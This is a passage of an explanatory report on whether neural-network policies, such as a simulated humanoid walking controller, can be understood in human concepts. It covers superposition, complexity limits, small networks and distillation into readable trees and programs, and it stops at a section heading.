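# Can the workings of a large neural-network policy be understood in human concepts?

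## What is a neural-network policy, and what would count as understanding it?

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The agent may be a robot, a character in a video game or a chess program. The rule may be a lookup table, a few lines of code or a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numbers a computer has adjusted by trial and error. An engineer can print every number in a neural-network policy and still have little idea why it chooses one action over another.

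Most of these networks are trained by reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a loop in which an agent receives an observation from its environment, chooses an action, and receives a new observation and usually a reward, a number that scores what has just happened. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. Some methods also build an explicit model of how the environment responds to actions. Model-free methods do not, so if a model-free network comes to contain information about its environment, nobody put it there deliberately.

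### One controller, from observation to action

A standard exercise in the field is to make a simulated humanoid walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. *Humanoid*, the task's reference page in the widely used Gymnasium library of training environments, gives the observation as a list of 376 numbers. Twenty-two of them are positions and angles, such as the height of the torso or the bend of the left knee, and 23 are the matching velocities. The other 331 are quantities from the physics simulator: the masses and inertias of the body parts, more velocities, and the forces acting at the joints and from outside. The action is a list of 17 numbers between −0.4 and 0.4, each giving the torque, or twisting force, at one joint. The controller produces new torques every 0.015 seconds, and a run lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds.

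The reward is crude by comparison. In v5, the newer version of Gymnasium's *Humanoid* task, the default reward at each time step is 5 points if the torso is between one and two metres high, plus 1.25 times the forward speed, minus small penalties for large torques and hard impacts. A robot that stays upright for a full run of 1,000 steps gets 5,000 points before penalties, and walking at one metre per second would add 1,250. The formula has no term for a stride, balance or a foot touching the ground, so if a trained network contains anything that corresponds to these, it arose in training.

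*Deep Neuroevolution* (2017) describes a controller for this task with 376 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units each, and 17 outputs. A unit is one small calculation, and a layer is a row of units that all receive the same numbers ("hidden" means only that the layer sits between input and output). Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies each of the 376 inputs by a weight of its own, adds up the products, adds one further number called a bias, and passes the total through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The result is the unit's activation. The second hidden layer does the same with the 256 activations of the first, and the outputs are 17 weighted sums of the activations of the second. In symbols, with x for the observation, a for the action, W for a table of weights and b for a list of biases:

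h₁ = tanh(W₁x + b₁)
h₂ = tanh(W₂h₁ + b₂)
a = W₃h₂ + b₃

The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, which stay fixed once training has ended. The activations change with every observation, 67 times a second, so each set of activations reflects what the network computes in one particular situation.

The parameters are easy to count:

- first hidden layer: 376 × 256 weights + 256 biases = 96,512
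- second hidden layer: 256 × 256 weights + 256 biases = 65,792
- outputs: 256 × 17 weights + 17 biases = 4,369

That makes 166,673 parameters, which *Deep Neuroevolution* rounds to 167,000. The network is small by the standards of deep learning, and much smaller than the ones the same researchers trained on Atari games. But it is about a hundred times the size of the largest network they knew of that had previously been evolved for a robot, which had 1,560 parameters.

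Of the network's 166,673 parameters, 7,168 are weights that have no effect because they are always multiplied by zero. They come from 28 of the 376 inputs, each of which feeds 256 weights. These inputs are always zero because they describe the fixed world in which the robot stands and other quantities that never vary. The v5 edition of the task leaves them out for that reason, according to Gymnasium, so the same network built for v5 would need only 159,505 parameters. Finding the idle weights requires studying the simulator and the inputs, since a weight's value alone does not show what it will be multiplied by.

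The numbers can be set in different ways. *Deep Neuroevolution* used a genetic algorithm. It kept a population of about 12,500 controllers, copied from the best 625 with small random changes, and repeated this for about 1,500 generations until the median run passed 6,000 points, a score at which earlier work had called the task solved. A more common approach trains a second kind of network alongside the policy. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) calls the policy the actor and the second network the critic. The critic is a value function, which estimates the total future reward to expect from the present situation (or from taking a given action in it). Training shifts the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, and after training the actor can run without the critic. The actor in *Soft Actor-Critic* also outputs a spread around each action, so that it tries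 variations as it learns, and this adds some parameters. The basic shape is still common. *Softmax Deep Double Deterministic Policy Gradients* (2020), for example, lists two layers of 256 units for both actor and critic on the humanoid.

Policies that take images as input usually begin with convolutional layers. In these layers, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so it responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image. The grid of activations that one filter produces is called a channel. The first layer of the Atari network in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) has 16 channels, produced by 8×8-pixel filters that move four pixels at a time.

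### Four things that "understanding" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and asked them to define the term whenever they made that claim. He was writing mainly about models that make predictions from data, but the complaint also applies to policies. Someone who claims to understand the humanoid's controller might mean that they can predict its behaviour, follow its calculation by hand, name what its parts represent, or state the algorithm it carries out, and being able to do one of these does not guarantee being able to do the others.

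People can predict what a policy will do without looking inside the network. An engineer who has watched the humanoid for hours might know that it falls when something pushes it from the left, and that is enough to decide where to use it and when to stand clear. Glanois and colleagues draw on a distinction between functional understanding, which covers what a thing is for and what it does, and mechanistic understanding, which covers its parts and how they cause the result. Prediction from watching relies on functional understanding. It takes little effort in familiar situations but is less reliable in new ones, where people most want to know what a policy will do.

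Simulatability is Lipton's term for being able to follow a model's calculation by hand. In the strictest sense, it means a person can take in the whole model at once, which he explains as being able to work through every step from input to output in reasonable time. The humanoid's controller needs 166,144 multiplications to compute a single action, which is one set of torques. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person working eight hours a day would take about 58 days to compute one action, and about 158 years without a day off to compute 15 seconds of walking. Lipton doesn't define "reasonable", but he points out that human limits leave room for only a few orders of magnitude of disagreement, and this controller fails on any reading.

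It fails because of its size, and other kinds of model can fail for the same reason. Lipton argues that a deep decision tree, a long list of rules or a linear model with very many inputs can be harder to take in than a compact neural network. With a tree, though, a person can get a single answer by following one path from the root to a leaf, however large the rest of the tree is. The humanoid's network has no such shortcut, because practically every parameter except the idle weights takes part in every action.

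There is no agreed way to measure simulatability either. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the correct answers. The notion is still in use, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes limiting the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable. But it's not obvious how much a person would gain from simulating a large model, beyond checking the computer's arithmetic. Someone who worked through all 166,144 multiplications would end up with 17 torques without knowing why they had those values. With a model of five or six parameters, people who work through the steps tend to see what the steps are for, which is probably why the definition sounds right.

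Being able to name the parts comes closer to what most people want. Lipton calls this decomposability, meaning that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one node of a medical decision tree might stand for all patients with blood pressure above a certain level. In a case he retells, a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the hospital's data they were, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had then used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of it. Someone could foresee this by seeing what the model does with the input "asthma", but not from the accuracy of its predictions alone. Likewise, if an engineer knew that one unit in the humanoid's network tracked whether the left foot was on the ground, they could work out what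 a faulty contact reading would do, or change that unit and see whether the gait changed.

But names can mislead. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. So even in a very simple model, the meaning of a weight depends on the other inputs. The inputs themselves also have to make sense, and 140 of the humanoid's are masses and inertias that few people could picture. Inside a network, a piece of information may be represented by a single unit or by a direction in the space of activations, which is a fixed weighted combination of many units. Researchers call either one a feature.

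Stating the algorithm means saying how the parts produce the behaviour. In an invented example, contact under the left foot together with a forward lean brings the right leg through sooner. Somebody who knew the whole algorithm could predict what the policy would do in untried situations, find the cause of a fault and repair it, or rewrite the policy as a readable program. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm from a network's internal features and the weights between them. Lipton's "algorithmic transparency" sounds similar but concerns the training procedure, for example whether it is certain to settle on a solution. Glanois and colleagues mostly set that notion aside because their subject, like this report's, is the trained policy.

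An explanation in words may provide none of this. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose the actions and a second model, trained on explanations from human players, described the strategy in words. The second model's explanations could be plausible and still have nothing to do with how the first model chose. He makes a similar point about people, whose brains are transparent in none of his three senses and whose account of a decision may come from a different process than the decision did. It seems fair to me to use the access that a network allows, even though one could reasonably object to asking more of a network than of a colleague. An engineer can stop a network, copy it, read every activation and change any weight, and so can test an explanation of it far more directly than an explanation of a colleague.

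### What counts as a concept

In this report, a concept is a property of a situation that a person can name or learn to recognise. Many concepts are everyday ones, such as "coin here", "wall ahead" or "falling over". Others take expertise, as when a chess player sees that a king is in danger and a beginner does not, or when a specialist in human movement identifies "double support", the part of each stride when both feet are on the ground. There may also be concepts that no person has yet. These would be regularities that a network picked up in training and that have no name in any language, but that somebody could learn to spot.

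Concepts of that last sort fall under the definition only if a person can learn them, and nobody knows whether that is possible until someone has tried. A network might also contain features that no person could learn to recognise, such as a particular mixture of two hundred joint angles, speeds and forces that helps with balance. Such a feature would not be a concept, even though a computer could calculate it to many decimal places. How much of a network a person can understand "in human concepts" therefore depends a good deal on which concepts are allowed, and allowing only everyday ones would exclude much of what a chess master knows.

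This raises the questions of why a person can read all 166,673 numbers and still not know what the controller bases its actions on, and whether a network like this contains concepts that a person would recognise, even though neither its designers nor its reward formula supplied any. Finding a concept in the activations is not enough to answer yes to the second question, because a network can carry information that has no effect on its behaviour. Researchers therefore train simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a concept from the activations, and also make deliberate changes inside the network, called interventions, to see whether its behaviour changes as expected.

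## Why is a policy hard to understand when every weight can be read?

At one number a second, a person could read the humanoid controller's 166,673 parameters in about 46 hours. However, the effect of one weight depends on others, and the parameters form about 14 billion pairs, which would take 440 years to read at the same pace. In most pairs, the two weights have little to do with each other, but the list of numbers doesn't show which pairs matter.

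Size is only part of the difficulty. A telephone directory can hold as many entries and still be easy to understand, because each entry makes sense by itself. But an engineer can learn almost nothing from a weight of 0.31 between two units without knowing what those units respond to.

The position of a number in the list doesn't help either. If somebody swaps two units in the first hidden layer, moving each unit's 376 incoming weights, bias and 256 outgoing weights with it, the next layer adds up the same products in a different order, and the robot walks as before, apart from tiny rounding errors. The 256 units can be arranged in 256! different orders, a number with 507 digits. Reversing the sign of a unit's bias and of every weight into and out of it also changes nothing, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). So if two engineers each train a controller, "unit 40" in one has no particular connection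 with "unit 40" in the other. This makes networks harder to compare, but it doesn't make any one of them harder to understand. All the reordered versions compute the same thing, so an explanation of one fits the rest once someone has changed the labels.

### Units that respond to several things

Many hidden units respond to several different things, which makes it much harder to name the role of each of the 512. Researchers call such units polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one that responds to city names, date formats, fragments of programming languages and people's names, depending on the context.

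One explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has units, as overlapping directions. It is easiest to see in a case small enough to work through by hand. Imagine a game in which three things matter, a coin, an enemy and a ladder, and a layer with only two units, A and B. With A's activation on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, each feature can have an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

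- coin: (1, 0)
- enemy: (−0.5, 0.87)
- ladder: (−0.5, −0.87)

When something comes into view, the network adds its arrow to the activations. The next layer reads a feature back by multiplying A and B by the two numbers in that feature's arrow and adding the results. It then replaces any negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU.

If only the coin is in view, A is 1 and B is 0. The total for the coin is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the totals for the enemy and the ladder are both −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. So the reading is perfect, even though two units are doing the work of three. If the coin and the enemy are both in view, A is 0.5 and B is 0.87, and the readings go wrong:

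| In view | A | B | Coin reading | Enemy reading | Ladder reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin and enemy | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two things in view at full strength, the network still identifies the right two but reads each at half strength. If the enemy is far away and enters at strength 0.5 instead, the coin's reading is 0.75 and the enemy's is 0. With all three in view at full strength, the arrows cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty screen.

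Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the coin, enemy and ladder appear together. If each is in view 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are in view only 0.7% of the time. The alternative, using A only for the coin and B only for the enemy, would miss the ladder every time it appeared, which is 5% of the time. If each were in view half the time, overlaps would also occur half the time, and the advantage would disappear. Features that are usually absent are called sparse, and superposition works only when features are sparse enough.

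In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained tiny networks to compress five made-up features, some more important than others, into a two-dimensional layer. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU step stored no more features than they had dimensions, because they had no way to remove the interference.

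Real layers have many more than two dimensions. A layer of 256 units has only 256 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network that can tolerate a little interference could therefore store far more features than it has units.

In the invented game, no single unit stands for the coin, although the network registers a lone coin perfectly. Unit A rises for a coin and falls for an enemy or a ladder. If A is at 0.5, there could be a coin and an enemy, a coin and a ladder, or a faint coin. An engineer who switched A off to learn what it does would disturb the network's readings of coins, enemies and ladders.

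The odd mixtures of features in a unit may depend partly on which features occur together. In the toy networks, features that never appeared at the same time ended up in opposite directions, while features that always appeared together took perpendicular directions if there was room. In a game-playing policy, two objects that never appear in the same level would be good candidates for sharing a unit. They may have nothing else in common, which would explain why a person can read a list of things that activate a unit and find no common theme.

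Polysemantic units may have causes other than superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats polysemanticity and superposition as related but distinct, and suggests that superposition causes some polysemantic units. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can produce polysemantic units even when a network has more units than features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) credits the toy results with showing that superposition definitely occurs in at least some situations, but Elhage and colleagues themselves call it very unclear what carries over to real networks. The humanoid's controller uses tanh instead of ReLU, so it may not store its features in the same way.

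If a network uses superposition, the activations still contain the features, but the engineer has to find their directions without knowing how many there are. Sparse autoencoders, which a later section describes, are an attempt to find these directions.

### Short to specify, long to describe

Even a complete list of features might be too long for anybody to use. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that a network defined by a short program may have no short description after training. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people understand and teach those lines. Training then produces millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them, but neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew could explain how a trained network chooses one Go move over another.

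Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on the idea that, at least so far, people have only understood things they could describe compactly. They then ask which skills can be described this way. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, no one has found a compact way to judge a position. Lillicrap and Kording say that a list of the rules of good play, ordered by importance, has a heavy tail, meaning that after any small number of rules, the ones left out still make a large difference. They add that people have long tried to capture good Go play in instructional books, largely without success.

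Lillicrap and Kording's other example is balloons. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from each other or from any general principle, so a person has to learn them one at a time. A network that deals with the everyday world has to store a huge number of such facts, and Lillicrap and Kording see no reason to expect a short summary of them. They also point out that, as of 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters. A person still couldn't understand a network of that size by reading its parameters.

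How much of this applies to a policy depends on how complex its world is. The humanoid's simulator contains only a jointed body, a floor and the laws of motion. Lillicrap and Kording accept that people should be good at building models where the world is simple, and give the example of the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. But a policy may still be complicated even if its world is simple. The rules of Go are short, but it is hard to work out what follows from them.

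A computer could rebuild every weight in the humanoid's controller from the training code, the simulator and the same random numbers, so in a sense the controller does have a short description. But that description doesn't help explain why the robot leans to the left, because anyone using it would have to repeat the training and would then face the same 166,673 numbers. Lillicrap and Kording therefore need to claim that there is no short description *that a person could use*. They make a plausible case for this in complicated domains, but they don't prove it.

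They also concede that there may be an "intermediate language", between the training code and the weights, in which people could describe how these networks work. They would expect a programmer who knew this language to be able to write a strong Go or image-recognition network directly, with no training. They had no such language to offer in 2019.

Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison with a gas, which physicists can describe by its temperature and pressure without following each atom, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique. They allow that a rough model could help predict something like eye movements. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know when a robot will fall doesn't need a description of its policy complete enough to make it walk. Their argument is therefore much stronger against understanding everything a network does than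 against understanding some of it.

### A test on a machine that people already understand

Better experiments might show what reading the weights does not. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a machine whose workings are already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console, as it started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The chip is not a policy, because it runs the games and doesn't choose the player's moves. But as with a neural network in a computer, they could run any experiment they liked on it. They knew every connection between its 3,510 transistors, and could record or disable any of them.

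They also knew what a good answer would look like. Most computer science students learn that a chip fetches an instruction, such as one to add two stored numbers, decodes it and switches on the circuits that carry it out. One of those circuits is an adder, which is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors made all three games fail, disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference, and disabling any one of another 186 made exactly one game fail. Someone who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that the chip had *Donkey Kong* transistors. Each transistor does some small general job, such as helping to add two digits, which one game happened to need during those few seconds and another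 did not.

Recording the transistors' activity was misleading in a different way. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, though Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they examined had no direct role in setting it. They then reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip depends on both signals, but finding them revealed little about how it processes information.

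That last result should worry anyone who looks for concepts in a policy, because a researcher may correctly find "coin here" in the activations, and correctly conclude that the network uses it, without knowing how the network gets from the coin to the jump.

The comparison with a policy has limits. The 6502 is a general-purpose machine, and the instructions for *Donkey Kong* sit in a memory cartridge, so researchers were unlikely to find the game in the transistors. A trained policy stores whatever it has learned about its game in its weights, so it is more reasonable to look for a coin unit than for a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Jonas and Kording also thought they could have learned more with better experiments, for example by making the chip repeat a single operation while they disabled parts of it, or if they had known beforehand to look for adders. They criticized the methods people were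 using and didn't claim that the chip was beyond understanding.

### How much computing an explanation takes

Some searches would take too long even for a computer. Suppose a policy decides whether to jump on the basis of 100 yes-or-no facts about the screen. It jumps, and someone suggests that it did so because an enemy was ahead and the agent was on the ground. For this to be a sufficient reason, the policy must jump whenever both facts hold, whatever the other 98 are. Checking every combination of those 98 at a billion a second would take about 10 trillion years.

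There may be cleverer ways than checking every combination. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, asked how much the cleverness could help, for models that take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. They compared decision trees, perceptrons (a single weighted sum with a threshold) and networks with several layers:

| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
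|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would reverse it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some facts fixed, how many of the possible inputs get a yes? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the other three classes, nobody knows a method that achieves this in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems appear to be harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete counting problems appear harder still. So two of the three questions are hardest to answer for the multilayer network, and the third is hardest for both it and the perceptron. Under a further unproved assumption, Barceló and colleagues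 also show that the first question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

Other results concern circuits, which are small groups of units and connections that carry out a particular job. Much of mechanistic interpretability relies on what Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call the circuit hypothesis, that networks might implement their abilities through such circuits. Even if they do, researchers still have to find them. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, report proofs that part of this kind of work remains computationally hard even when many of the practical obstacles are removed. They also prove that accepting an approximate answer doesn't avoid the difficulty.

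These worst-case results show that no efficient method works for *every* network, assuming the standard beliefs about complexity are right. The proofs use networks built to encode difficult puzzles, and a network trained to walk may look nothing like them. Software regularly solves large scheduling problems that are NP-complete in general, because the ones that come up in practice have structure it can exploit. The proof about approximation also doesn't rule out that particular networks are easy.

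Barceló and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their questions concern single decisions, whereas someone who wants to understand a policy usually wants to know how it behaves in general. They also don't claim that computing time measures how well a person understands something, and their own table gives a reason to doubt that it does. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for a decision tree, yet a small tree is one of the easiest models to read. People don't normally need the smallest reason anyway. An engineer would be happy with one that was slightly too long or that failed in a few unusual situations.

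### What reinforcement learning adds

Nearly everything so far applies to any neural network. Policies trained by reinforcement learning have further complications and have been studied less. *200 COP in MI*, a post in a series on 200 concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability, predicts that they will be harder to reverse-engineer than other networks. Its author specialises in language models and calls the post's views on reinforcement learning fairly uninformed, so the prediction is an educated guess.

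Unlike an image classifier, which learns from a fixed set of photographs, a policy learns from the situations its own actions lead to. Whether an action is good also depends on what the policy will do next. Walking to the foot of a ladder, for example, is worthwhile only if the policy will then climb it. As the policy improves, the situations change, and weights that helped an early, clumsy version may stay in the network after they stop being useful. *200 COP in MI* calls these leftovers "vestigial organs" and predicts that there will be many. A feature that seems to be about recovering from a stumble could be one. The post suggests training a new network to copy the finished policy, since the copy would skip the clumsy stage and might have fewer of them.

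The same dependence limits what researchers can observe. If a humanoid only walks forward, recording its activations gives them no information about what its units would do if it walked backwards.

Training environments can also be so narrow that two different concepts always go together. In the platform game *CoinRun*, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent still went to the end of the level and otherwise played correctly. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "get to the end" required the same actions and earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured one over the other. A unit that becomes active near the coin might respond to the coin, to the wall behind it or to the end of the level, and a researcher can only tell which by testing it in levels where these are separated.

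Policies with memory are even harder to understand. The humanoid's controller computes its torques from the present observation alone, but other policies carry some activations over from one step to the next, so the same screen can produce different activations depending on what happened earlier. A unit might be active because the agent picked up a key 200 steps ago, and a researcher who compared activations only with the current screen would find no pattern.

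A network that chooses actions may also estimate value, the expected future reward. *Soft Actor-Critic* uses separate networks for the two jobs, but many policies use most of the same layers for both. A feature for "enemy nearby" could then lower the value estimate without affecting what the agent does. A probe would find this feature just as easily as one that made the agent run away.

### Is there a short description to find?

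One reply to these difficulties is that the weights training produces aren't arbitrary. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that the main obstacle is complexity rather than lack of access, because researchers can record every weight, activation and training update. They think there are underlying regularities, and point to simple laws that predict a network's performance and patterns that recur across networks and tasks.

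This is encouraging, but the theory Simon and colleagues have in mind would mostly describe training, not how an individual trained policy works. It would rely largely on coarse averages, like the pressure of a gas, so it might predict how well a controller of a given size will walk without explaining why a particular controller leans to the left. Lillicrap and Kording could accept nearly all of it, since they also thought training was the part people could hope to understand.

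Evidence from inside trained networks is more relevant. Elhage and colleagues note that curve-detecting units reliably appear in sufficiently sophisticated vision networks. If separate training runs keep producing the same features, one description can apply to many networks, and the 507-digit number of possible orderings matters much less. For policies, the closest thing to a counterexample to Lillicrap and Kording's argument is an analysis, covered in a later section, of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

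Lillicrap and Kording's idea of ranking rules by importance suggests a way to test their view on a particular policy. Researchers could write down what they think the policy does, most important rule first, and measure how well the rules alone choose actions in situations the researchers hadn't used to write them. In noughts and crosses, the score would reach its maximum after three rules. If a few dozen rules scored nearly as well as the network itself, Lillicrap and Kording would be wrong about that policy. If the score was still rising slowly after several thousand rules, they would probably be right.

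A stricter test would be to build part of the network by hand from the description, replace the original part with it and see whether the robot still walks. It would also make sense to try the methods first on networks whose algorithm is already known, as Jonas and Kording did with their chip. Success in such tests would be fairly conclusive, but failure would be harder to interpret, because there might be no short description or people might have looked for it in the wrong terms.

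## Would a smaller network or a readable program avoid the problem?

Training smaller networks would solve the problem if size were its only cause, and some researchers have trained very small ones. In *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2018) trained networks with no hidden layers to play ten Atari games. Each network had one neuron, or unit, for each joystick action the game allows, which meant between 6 and 18 neurons. The 18-neuron version has about 3,000 connections, compared with about 436,000 in a network that OpenAI had trained on the same games with a similar evolutionary method.

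The tiny networks scored higher than OpenAI's on four of the ten games, including *Qbert* (1,250 points against 147.5) and *Phoenix* (4,600 against 4,041). They scored lower on the other six, including *Kangaroo* (1,200 against 11,200). The comparison is rough, because Cuccu and colleagues stopped every game after 1,000 frames to save computing time, and most games award more points in longer runs.

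### Where the complexity goes

The six neurons receive a description of the screen instead of the screen itself. A separate program first shrinks the screen to 70 × 80 grey pixels and then describes it using a dictionary of stored pictures. The program finds the stored picture most similar to the screen, subtracts it, finds the picture most similar to what remains, and continues until little is left or it reaches a limit. The network's input is a string of ones and zeros recording which pictures the program used. The dictionary starts empty. When the program describes a screen badly during training, it stores the leftover part as a new picture. In *Qbert*, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, the first picture showed the starting screen, and later ones showed lit cubes, the player's character and an enemy.

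With a dictionary of 50 pictures, a six-neuron network has 342 weights, because each neuron receives a one or zero for each picture, the previous outputs of all six neurons and a constant. These weights would fit on one printed page. But the dictionary usually holds 30 to 50 pictures by the end of training, and at 5,600 pixels each, they contain 168,000 to 280,000 numbers. The complete policy is therefore slightly larger than the humanoid's controller, and nearly all of it is outside the neural network.

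Cuccu and colleagues reasonably reply that their image program is too simple to be making the decisions. It only subtracts pictures, so the 342 weights must contain whatever skill the policy has. People can also look at a stored picture, which they can't do with a weight. Still, to find out why the character jumped, someone has to work out what each of the 50 inputs stands for, and the answer is not always as simple as "enemy". Each picture covers the whole screen, so the same enemy a few centimetres to the left may need another picture. Games with many small moving parts tended to need more than 100 pictures.

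Other small policies are also small only in the part that chooses actions. *Structured Control Nets for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaced the 512-unit layer that normally chooses the actions in an Atari network with an 8-unit layer and a set of direct weighted sums, but left the convolutional layers, which process the image, unchanged. The smaller network was competitive across 60 games, although the comparison counted ties as wins for it. Four units did about as well on many of the games tested.

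The best-known example is a controller that keeps a car in its lane, with a design that borrows from the nervous system of a tiny worm. According to *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner and colleagues, 2020), it has 19 control neurons, which receive 32 features of the camera image and have 253 connections. The complete system has 75,000 trainable parameters, according to IST Austria's press release *New Deep Learning Models* (2020). Even if every connection had five parameters of its own, the 19-neuron part would account for less than 2% of that total. Most of the rest belong to a convolutional network that turns the camera image into the 32 features, and both parts learned together from many hours of human driving around Boston.

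The team tested the system on a real car. A standard memory network, an LSTM, was best at matching recorded human steering but failed to drive properly once the researchers added disturbances. They report that the 19-neuron controller coped well with noisy images, and they also claim to have identified the role of every cell in any driving decision. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) describes a neuron in a controller of this type whose activity depends on the car's heading and its distance from the centre of the lane, and which provides finer control when the car is to the right of the centre. A driver would recognise that role, but the neuron gets its information from the 32 features, so a full explanation would also need to cover how 75,000 parameters turn a picture of a road into the information that the car is right of centre.

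Small networks also differ in how closely their neurons' activity follows the road. Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, trained several kinds of 19-neuron network on the lane-keeping task and measured this for each neuron. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average correlation on a summer drive ranged from 0.38 for one kind of network to 0.67 for another. The number of neurons can't explain the difference, since all the networks had 19.

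It is less clear that the networks with higher scores are easier to understand. Farsang and Grosu correlated neuron activity with the network's own steering output, which follows the road when the car drives well. If all 19 neurons only copied the steering command, the network would get a perfect score, but an engineer who looked inside it would learn nothing about how the command was computed.

### Copying a policy into a tree

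A different approach is to keep the large network as a teacher and train something readable to imitate it, which researchers call distillation. The student is often a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is the ball above the paddle?" that ends in an action. The procedure behind VIPER, a method that Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, goes roughly as follows:

1. Let the trained network play, and record each situation along with the action it chose.
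2. Fit a tree to these records. The fitting program looks for the one question that best separates situations with different actions, splits the records by the answer, and repeats this within each group.
3. Let the tree play. It makes mistakes and gets into situations the network never met. Record these too, with the action that the *network* would have chosen in each.
4. Fit a new tree to all the records so far, and repeat.

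The third step matters because a student trained only on an expert's games has no examples of how to recover from a mistake. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared students trained with and without this step and found that copying only the expert's own games worked less well.

VIPER also gives more weight to situations where the choice of action matters more. The weight is the teacher's estimate of total future reward minus its estimate after the worst available action. If the estimate for a character at the edge of a cliff is 100 points, or 0 if it steps off, that situation gets a weight of 100. In an empty corridor, where the best action leads to 100 points and the worst to 99, the weight is 1. A small tree has room for only a few questions, and the weights make the fitting program use them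 on situations like the cliff.

### Copying a policy into a program

A program can contain arithmetic as well as questions, so it can express some rules much more briefly than a tree can. Verma and colleagues distilled neural networks into programs in 2018. In this kind of method, a researcher chooses a small programming language, such as one with sensor readings, addition, multiplication and "if". A search procedure then writes candidate programs, compares their actions with the network's, and modifies the better ones. There are far too many possible programs to try them all, and Glanois and colleagues warn that the search becomes very difficult when a policy has many inputs.

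For an easy task the result can be remarkably short. Kohler and colleagues print a program for *MountainCar*, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley by rocking back and forth. The program has two inputs, the car's position p and its velocity v, and computes a score for each of three actions:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
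- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The program then takes the action with the highest score. At the bottom of the valley, p is about −0.5. If the car is rolling left at a speed of 0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and the program pushes left. If the car is rolling right at the same speed, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, and the program pushes right. So the program mostly pushes the car the way it is already going, as a parent does with a child on a swing. Because there are only nine numbers, a person can work out this rule from the arithmetic and then predict what the car will do without calculating anything.

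### Does a readable policy play worse?

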